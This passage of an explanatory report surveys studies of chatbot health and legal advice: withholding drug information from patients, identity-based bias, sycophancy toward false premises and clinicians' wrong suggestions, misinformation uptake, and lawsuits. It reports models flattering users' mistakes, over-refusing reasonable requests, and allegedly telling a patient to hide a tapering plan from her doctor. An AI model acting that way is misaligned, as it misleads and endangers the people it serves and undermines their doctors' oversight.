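| What would you recommend? | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |

When asked the general question, 25 of the 41 models recommended the drug in all three answers to the clinician and in none of the three to the patient. Asking about medication reduced the gap between clinicians and patients from 74 percentage points to 12. The models could therefore give patients the information, but usually only when asked about medication, and a person who doesn't know that an approved drug exists has little reason to ask.

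The models also gave clinicians more detail. They included a dose in 70 of 240 mentions of the drug to clinicians, but in only 4 of 265 mentions to patients and caregivers. Across all the cases, they recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians.

The answers may have differed for reasons other than the role of the person asking. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, while the caregiver's named it in six and the patient's in seven. The patient's version also contained misspellings and run-on sentences. Flathers and colleagues can't separate these effects. They also deliberately set no standard for a correct answer.

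Some caution towards patients is defensible. A patient who describes symptoms without a diagnosis may not have the disorder the clinician named. Loss of control over eating, for example, also occurs in bulimia, for which the models rated lisdexamfetamine a poor choice. There was less reason to withhold advice in *IatroBench*'s alprazolam case, where the patient was already taking the drug and needed to know how to stop safely.

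### Legal rights and benefits

Paired tests of legal advice are harder to find. *What's in a Name?* (2024), an early paired test, varied the names in requests for advice that did not concern legal rights. It found that GPT-4's answers differed by race and gender, including the opening offers the model suggested in negotiations.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether chatbots' answers change with who is asking. They used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose sex, age and ethnicity were on record. They added an identical question to the end of each conversation, such as "Can I refuse to let my employer track my location through my phone?", and measured how likely the model was to answer yes. A yes favours the person asking in this example, but in other questions a no does.

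Llama 3 gave women and non-binary people more favourable legal answers than men. Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than white users, and people of mixed ethnicity less favourable ones. Across all the groups studied, the two models' legal biases tended to run in opposite directions, so switching models could replace one bias with another.

Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for US government benefits, even though gender didn't affect eligibility. Someone wrongly told that they didn't qualify might believe it and never apply.

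The average effects were small. For gender and ethnicity, the paper's charts show shifts of roughly 0.1 or less in log odds. A shift of 0.1 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. Kearney and colleagues also chose the legal and medical questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence is most likely to matter. Some people had stated their identity earlier in the conversation, and others had discussed controversial subjects, so the results can't show that dialect or word choice alone changed the advice. Newer models may not have the same biases.

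### Questions in other languages

The effect of language is harder to test than the effect of a name, because translating a question can change its meaning. Bilen and colleagues wrote their diet prompts in Turkish with no English version for comparison, so it is unclear whether the language contributed to the calorie shortfall. The triage audit that found harmful effects of homelessness found no such effect for the patient's language, but it apparently mentioned that language in the case description rather than asking the question in it.

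Flathers and colleagues tested only in English and name other languages as a priority for future tests. The weaker Spanish answers about voting are a reason to expect weaker health advice in Spanish too, but they don't show how much weaker. Medical facts, unlike a county's voting rules, are much the same everywhere, so a model may have more good Spanish material to draw on for health than for voting. It could still leave out a warning it would include in English.

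## False claims picked up from users and from the web

A chatbot that can state a fact correctly may still contradict it when the user's question contains a mistake. It may also repeat a falsehood from a web page that was in its training data or that it retrieved before answering.

### Questions that contain a mistake

Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, the painkiller known in Britain as paracetamol. Someone who doesn't know this might ask a chatbot why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. A good answer would explain that they are the same drug, because a person who takes both could exceed the safe dose without realising it.

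In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models 50 requests that wrongly treated a drug's brand name and generic name as two different drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini went along with the mistake all 50 times, and Llama 3 8B did so 47 times. Llama 3 70B did best, but it refused only 21 requests. The team had already found that all five models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so these results reflect sycophancy rather than ignorance.

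Simple instructions led the models to refuse more often. When the prompt allowed refusal, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When the prompt also included an instruction to recall the relevant facts about the drugs, both models rejected 47 and gave the right reason. Llama 3 8B also refused more often, but usually without the right reason, so a user would still not have learned that the two drugs were the same. Unlike permission to refuse, a hint about the relevant fact is also of little use to people who don't know which fact they have wrong.

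Further training worked even better on the false requests. After training on 300 examples, GPT-4o mini rejected all 100 false requests about cancer drugs that were not in the examples, up from 12. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the retrained Llama 3 8B complied with only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this balance acceptable because the models explained their refusals, though users with reasonable requests might disagree.

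These models are old, and the professional legal tools described earlier corrected most false premises, so sycophancy isn't inevitable. But mistakes that are harder to recognise can still mislead newer models.

### A clinician's wrong suggestions

In March 2026, Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*). They ran some models at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 variants. Each variant first listed possible diagnoses and next steps on its own, then received the case again with a clinician's opinion and an instruction to do its own analysis.

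The researchers wrote expert opinions, which included the correct diagnosis, and misleading opinions, which left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly take, some of them dangerous. Expert opinions raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of that gain probably came from models copying the diagnosis from the opinion. Misleading opinions lowered the share by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, but had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro.

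The models also repeated harmful next steps. Clinicians had graded each step by how badly it could hurt the patient. The researchers ran every case 20 times, and the table shows the share of harmful steps that appeared in at least one of the 20 answers.

| Potential harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
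| Severe | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

Someone who reads only one answer faces a lower risk than these figures suggest. A step with a 5% chance of appearing in any one answer has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 answers.

Models also suggest some of these steps without the clinician's opinion. When the opinion was included, the average share of the harmful steps in an answer rose by 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o but by about half a point at most for Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini would probably have suggested most of its harmful steps anyway.

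Lopez and colleagues tried several remedies, including beginning the clinician's message with an admission of doubt ("I am not confident in my reasoning") and telling the model that the clinician was inexperienced. With these instructions, the share of moderately harmful steps that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash included in more than half their answers fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, and the models still benefited from expert opinions. For potentially fatal steps, the share fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%, and one version of the instructions led GPT-5 to repeat more of them. Judging by the percentages, there were only 27 such steps, too few to show whether the instructions work for the most dangerous advice.

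Another remedy was to keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the 20 answers. Across all the models, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones. The 32.1% includes steps that appeared only once in 20 answers, so the benefit over reading one answer is smaller than this drop. Few people would ask a question 20 times, but a developer could build the check into a product.

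Reasoning more before answering made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct. In a separate test, a clinician argued against the diagnosis the model had chosen.

| Model | Switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one | Switched from the right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

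GPT-4o accepted almost any argument, so its agreement was no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning seldom accepted a wrong argument, but it also rejected the right one about three times out of four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician asserted a wrong one without reasons (74%) than when the clinician gave reasons for it (43%). GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons.

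Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians who use easily swayed models to get the model's answer before giving their own opinion. Patients could do the same by describing their symptoms before saying what they think is wrong, but the researchers didn't test this.

### False claims in hospital notes and Reddit posts

People also paste in text that someone else wrote, such as a letter from a hospital. Omar and colleagues, who ran the large paired test of emergency cases, studied how often models accept false medical claims in such text and published the results in The Lancet Digital Health in January 2026. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* gives the study's size as 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives it as nine models and more than a million prompts.

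Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* tested whether models accept false medical claims in three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes, in each of which doctors had inserted one false recommendation; 140 health myths from social media; and 300 short invented cases that doctors had checked. The models accepted 32% of the false claims overall, including 46.1% of those in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit.

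*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* shows that the false claims differed in content as well as style, although Science-Based Medicine, which gives less detail on the design, describes them as the same claims in different styles. One discharge note recommended cold milk for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, while one of the myths involved rectal garlic. Several models endorsed some of the myths, including that one. Cold milk sounds like ordinary advice, so it may be harder to reject in any style. The models also accepted few false claims in the invented cases, so professional wording alone probably doesn't explain the high rate for discharge notes.

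The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of texts. If the models accepted about 8.9% of the claims in the invented cases as well, discharge notes must have made up

(32 − 8.9) ÷ (46.1 − 8.9) = 62%

of the total. The 32% is therefore a poor estimate for the informal messages that people usually type. It could also be too low for someone who pastes in a hospital letter, because the researchers asked the models to look for incorrect information. A patient is more likely to ask what the letter means, which gives the model less reason to question it.

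The researchers also presented each claim with ten kinds of faulty argument. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when they added that many people believed the claim, perhaps because models have learned to associate that phrase with misinformation. It rose from 32% to 35% when they added that a senior clinician endorsed the claim. This rise is small compared with the gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts, although Science-Based Medicine treats deference to doctors as the main danger.

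Cha reports in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* that the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of the false claims and the worst more than half. The first figure refers to GPT-4o, which accepted 10.6%. It ranked first on a score that combined resisting false claims with recognising faulty arguments, but a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, apparently accepted fewer false claims. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none because it refused to answer almost everything.

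Gemma-3-4B, one of the worst models, accepted up to 64% of the false claims. It is very small, so its result is weak evidence about the main consumer chatbots. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Medical training didn't reliably help, and medically trained models often did worse than general ones.

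### An eye disease that does not exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented "bixonimania", a condition that supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. They published two blog posts about it and two preprints, which are papers that other scientists have not yet reviewed.

The papers were full of signs that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the funding came partly from the "Sideshow Bob Foundation". The authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab. One paper stated outright that it was made up.

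By April 2024, three chatbots were treating bixonimania as a real condition, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers followed questions that named bixonimania, which made the mistake easier by implying that the disease existed. Others followed descriptions of discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested real causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out.

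Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how false information gets into training text, but the earliest answers probably drew on web search. Chatbots were citing the condition within weeks, and developers usually need months to train and release a new model.

Chatbots can also pick up false claims from their training text. NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, reports that corrupting 0.001% of a model's training text with misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm. In a trillion words, that is 10 million words, far more than two blog posts and two papers contain. But a tiny amount of text may be enough to make a chatbot treat an invented disease as real because, unlike famous vaccine myths, it isn't contradicted by other pages.

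People were fooled as well. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) withdraws a journal article on dark skin around the eyes. The editor's reason was that three references were irrelevant, including one to bixonimania, a fictitious disease. The article's authors disagreed with the decision. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made bixonimania look more credible to the models, though she didn't test this separately.

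The preprint server has since removed both papers. Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after Nature reported on the experiment in April 2026. As with the bromide case, the corrected answers are weak evidence of improvement, because a search for bixonimania now leads to articles about the hoax. The experiment showed that chatbots can repeat an obvious fake, but it did not measure how often they do.

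### Stem-cell clinics as sources

Businesses have more to gain than researchers do from getting their pages into chatbots' answers. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (November 2026) reports the results of 540 queries to six chatbots about stem cells and Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. A typical question was "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" The answers contained 5,025 links, an average of about nine each. Of these links, 23.4%, or about two per answer, led to for-profit businesses that sell treatments.

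| Chatbot or model | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, said that many of the stem-cell businesses made unsupported claims that they could treat these conditions. He thinks stem-cell research is promising, but that much more is needed to confirm any benefit for the three conditions. Earlier research found that clinics selling unproven stem-cell treatments exaggerate the benefits, play down the risks and use scientific language to look legitimate. A parent who follows a link from an answer about autism could therefore land on a sales page that looks like medical information.

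Of the for-profit links, 17.3% went to clinics that offered applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people, rather than stem cells. The researchers had not asked about this therapy, and they suspect that the clinics created pages about stem cells purely to appear in more searches. Without these clinics, for-profit providers account for about 19% of all links.

These figures count links, so they don't show how often the answers were wrong. A chatbot could cite a clinic while explaining that the clinic's treatment is unproven. Grok had the fewest links to sellers, yet it gave more highly problematic answers than any other chatbot in Tiller's audit, whose topics included stem cells.

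The problem is older than chatbots. *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (2024), a post on a stem-cell blog, says that Google Search had for years ranked unproven clinics at least as high as universities or the US National Institutes of Health. It found that Google's new AI summaries were using the same clinics as sources. A chatbot that relies on a search engine's ranking can pick up the same poor sources.

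### Whether web search makes answers more reliable

None of these studies put the same health questions to the same chatbot with search on and off, so the effect of search on health answers is uncertain. It probably depends on which pages exist. Search should help when a question has an official, current answer that is easy to find. Most citations in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's voting audit led to government sites, but in the stem-cell study, government and other public institutions supplied only 3.7% of the links. Research institutions supplied the most, 49.1%, followed by sellers. On questions like those in the stem-cell study, search can add false claims that the model might not have made from memory.

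*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with web search often answer from snippets, the few lines a search engine shows for each result, without opening the page. The test included changes to US drug labels, where outdated information could harm a patient. A snippet might contain an old warning, or a clinic's claim without the qualification further down the page.

AI summaries may also draw on pages that people would otherwise miss. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), people may look at as few as the first three to five search results, while studies outside health have found that Google's AI Overviews also cite lower-ranked pages. Those pages could include a useful study or a clinic's advertisement.

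The range from 0.8% to 53% in the stem-cell study suggests companies can do much to keep sellers out of their chatbots' sources. Better sources would not fix sycophancy, though, because the models in Chen's test already had the right information about the drugs and still went along with the user's mistake.

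## How people use, trust and check the answers

A wrong answer harms someone only if they act on it. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 15% of US adults used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, but that figure doesn't show what they decided or whether they checked the answer first.

### A month of diaries from 25 patients

Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, followed 25 patients in China for four weeks. The patients had conditions ranging from migraine to breast cancer, expected several medical visits that month and had used chatbots before. They picked their own chatbots, most often Doubao, a popular Chinese one, and kept a daily diary of what they asked chatbots and clinicians.

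Of the 587 diary entries that recorded a consultation, 478 (81%) involved only a chatbot, 80 involved both a chatbot and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician. Most patients still saw a clinician at least once (22 of 25). On about three quarters of the days when they did (80 of 109), they also consulted a chatbot.

The study can't show how many people skip the doctor, because it recruited people who already planned to see one. It may also exaggerate how often patients turn to chatbots. Cao and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for each entry that recorded a consultation and nothing for days without one, and asking a chatbot is the easiest way to have a consultation to record. Most participants were women with university degrees, and the average age was 25.

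Some of the diaries describe cases where chatbots helped. A 21-year-old with a perforated eardrum asked two chatbots about inflammation in her ear. Both treated it as serious and recommended an ear examination, and she decided at once to go to hospital. A woman with thyroid cancer used a chatbot to compare three operations before choosing one. Cao and colleagues note that appointments in China's large public hospitals are often very short, so a patient may have little other chance to go through the options.

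Another patient had a fever that blood tests couldn't explain. A chatbot listed many possible causes, and she tried to rule them out herself. She recovered without a diagnosis, so it is hard to say whether the list helped. The researchers deliberately didn't correct the chatbots' advice during the study, and the benefits are self-reported. Unlike participants in the Oxford study, these patients could take what they had read to a doctor, which may partly explain why the diaries seem more encouraging than the Oxford results.

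### Telling good answers from bad ones

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) tested whether people without medical training can recognise a bad answer. The 300 participants rated answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and an AI model had written the others. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones.

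Participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more trustworthy than the doctors' answers. They rated the inaccurate ones about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. The model was an early one, and participants were reading about other people's problems with no reason to look anything up. Even with a better model, though, readers who can't recognise a bad answer can't tell when a usually reliable chatbot has made a mistake. Readers of legal advice similarly preferred ChatGPT's answers when they didn't know the source.

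Doctors should notice mistakes more easily, particularly if they can see the evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians and CORA, a system that retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites them in its answers. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering a question alone, they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. Most of CORA's answers were right, but the invitation to take part didn't mention that some were wrong.

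The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| Situation | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
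| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they usually abandoned their own correct one. The citations may have misled them. But the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more inclined to see support in the passages. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so they can't separate the two explanations. The 35% is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 17% to 53%.

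It is similarly uncertain how much of the gain in accuracy came from CORA, because no group reconsidered its answers without it. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the question. A second look probably does not explain all of it, because physicians corrected far more answers when they judged that CORA's sources supported the change.

### Fewer disclaimers

Chatbots now say less often that they are not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave models from several years the same 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers to the questions that contained a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

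The researchers counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor didn't count. That explains how disclaimers could almost disappear while most answers in Tiller's February 2025 audit still recommended seeing a professional.

The trend since then is less clear. Pu and colleagues searched ChatGPT's health answers for sentences in which the model limited its role with the words "I can't" or "I cannot". Such sentences appeared in 6% of GPT-5.3's answers in the standard app and in 0.8% of ChatGPT Health's. But they appeared in about 25% of the app answers from GPT-5.4, which was tested with web search and longer reasoning. This measure is narrower than Sharma's, so these percentages can't be read as a continuation of Sharma's.

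None of these studies compared people who saw a disclaimer with people who didn't, so it is uncertain how much the loss of disclaimers matters. Cao and colleagues repeatedly told their participants that chatbots can't replace professional care, and the participants still consulted a chatbot in 95% of their entries. The warning didn't tell them to stop, so this doesn't show that they ignored it. A specific instruction, such as to call an ambulance if a headache came on suddenly, seems more likely to change what someone does than a standard sentence about not being a doctor, but this is a guess.

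### Medical chatbots in OpenAI's store

Users can also choose a chatbot presented as a medical specialist. OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom versions of ChatGPT, which other people create by adding instructions, files or tools. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) catalogued 6,233 medical versions in January 2026. More than 85% had fewer than 100 conversations, and 91% had no user rating. One creator had published 690 of the 6,233.

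The researchers tested 1,500 chatbots: the 1,000 most used, the 250 least used and 250 from the middle. They gave each chatbot a clinical scenario from MedQA, the exam collection used in the Oxford study, and asked the same question five times. They scored the answers with automated measures. On the main measure of factual accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, between 25% and 30% of the chatbots scored below 0.8.

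Among the 1,000 most used chatbots, popularity was almost unrelated to this score. The correlation between the number of conversations and accuracy was −0.03, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in accuracy that popularity could account for:

(−0.0347)² = 0.0012, or about 0.1%

User reviews were no better as a guide. A chatbot may have thousands of conversations only because it has a good name or appeared early in the store.

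However, the test has a serious weakness: repeating one scenario five times shows how consistent a chatbot is on that scenario, but is little evidence of its accuracy on other medical questions. The chatbots also run on OpenAI's models, so many may have given much the same answer, in which case any correlation with popularity would be small. Ogundoyin and colleagues found the highest risk of hallucination in the middle and bottom groups, though, so popularity may still be somewhat informative across the whole store.

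The researchers also used an automated review, which flagged 54.3% of the most used chatbots and 33.6% of the least used as probably breaking OpenAI's usage policies, for example with names or descriptions that suggest medical authority. Of the 170 chatbots that could send data to outside services, only 43% had a privacy policy that the researchers could open. People who type their medical history into the other 57% have no easy way to find out where it goes.

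### Lawsuits over health answers

In 2026, several people and families sued OpenAI over health advice from ChatGPT. The reports below appeared soon after the filings, before any court had tested the claims.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He had a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs' arteries usually caused by blood clots. Quartz (2026) reports that he had asked ChatGPT-4o about dizziness and unstable blood pressure for months. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and that he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes.

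Winters says that for six weeks ChatGPT blamed something else for his symptoms. According to Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers, ChatGPT also appealed to his faith to make him rely on it more. His eight claims include negligence and violations of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. OpenAI says its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. To show that the advice injured him, Winters would need to establish what ChatGPT wrote, that he would have sought care sooner without the advice, and that earlier treatment would have prevented some of the harm.

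There is more evidence so far in the case of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy. Wan had taken lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, for several years. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that she was about to lose her job and worried that problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT wrote a schedule to take her off the drug in about 25 days, later sped it up, described her symptoms as part of recovery, and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan.

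Wan died on 12 February 2026. Her parents sued in California in October, claiming that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A New York Times report on the chat logs, cited by WPXI, found that she had raised concerns about reducing the drug at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually didn't.

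The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. This fits the family's claim, because frequent seizures raise the risk of such a death and stopping medication makes seizures more likely. It doesn't prove the claim, since people who take their medication can die this way too.

Wan's case also complicates the criticism of cautious chatbots, because a model that treated her and the patient in Gringras's *IatroBench* alike would fail one of them. Gringras counted Claude's refusal to give that patient a schedule for reducing alprazolam as a harmful omission. That patient was running out of pills, whereas Wan could have kept taking her drug while she asked her doctor about the side effects.

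Two other cases involve drugs. In one, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that he went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. In the other, Leila Turner-Scott, whose son died of an overdose, says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* that ChatGPT gave him false information and did not actively encourage him to seek help. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said he had used an earlier version that is no longer available.

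A handful of lawsuits can't show how often chatbots cause harm, because people whom ChatGPT correctly sent to hospital have no reason to sue. But Winters and Wan consulted ChatGPT repeatedly, which raises the possibility that its advice changes with repeated use. Most audits can't test this because the auditors send a single message in a fresh chat. Pu and colleagues cite the allegation about Winters's religion as an example of personalised behaviour that outside researchers can't reproduce through the API.

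### Which precautions have evidence behind them

Good but indirect evidence supports giving the chatbot full details. Models did better in the Oxford study when they had the whole scenario, and in Google's SymptomAI study when they asked questions, but neither study tested whether telling people to include more detail works. People could reasonably apply the findings by answering SymptomAI's standard questions in their first message, including how quickly the problem came on.

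Asking a chatbot what it has left out is less certain to help. Specific questions can work very well. For example, a mention of medication led models to recommend the approved drug for binge-eating disorder in most answers to patients. But a person has to suspect that a drug exists to ask about it. A general request such as "What did you leave out?" needs no such knowledge, but DeLucia's AI graders were poor at finding omissions in medical answers. The request is easy to make and may turn up something useful, but the answer may still be incomplete after the chatbot lists some missing points.

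Opening the cited source can expose dead links, invented references and advertisements, but it is much less reliable for catching answers that misrepresent a real source. In the CORA study, three physicians each rated the citations for 192 questions. When most of them thought at least one citation supported the answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. A missing or irrelevant source is therefore a good reason for doubt. But the percentages imply that CORA got 24 of the 192 questions wrong and that most of the physicians thought a citation supported the wrong answer in 11 of those cases. Patients would probably miss more of these errors than the physicians did.

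Few people seem to open the sources. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that when a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits. The figure covers searches on every subject, and people may be more careful when they search about their health.

Asking again in a new chat helps with errors that come and go, and disagreement between the two answers is a useful warning. If a chatbot gets a question wrong in one of every ten attempts, two independent attempts will both be wrong only 1% of the time (0.1²). But agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right, because some errors persist. ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and at that rate two attempts would both be wrong about 77% of the time (0.875²). All ten Markup staff who asked New York's chatbot about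 housing vouchers got a wrong answer.

A new chat may at least lead to new sources. When Pu and colleagues repeated questions to GPT-5.4 by the same route, most of the cited web pages changed, and the websites they came from overlapped by only 39% on average. Someone who opens both sets of links will usually see more evidence than one answer provided. However, Kopka and colleagues warn that picking the more comforting answer could lead people with a real emergency to stay at home.

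The advice to use official services for urgent or binding matters rests mostly on common sense. No study here randomly assigned people with emergencies to call an ambulance or ask a chatbot, and none should. Many people in the Oxford study's control group used the National Health Service's website, but the group chose the right level of care no more often than chatbot users did. Reading an official page may therefore not be enough when symptoms are alarming. Unlike a web page, an emergency call handler can ask questions and send help.

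The case for checking an official source is stronger for a voting deadline or an eviction notice, because the election office or the court decides whether a ballot or a reply arrives in time, and a chatbot's mistake won't extend the deadline. The source has to be the rule or the office itself, because other information on a government website can be wrong. New York's chatbot was on a city website and still gave a wrong answer about vouchers.
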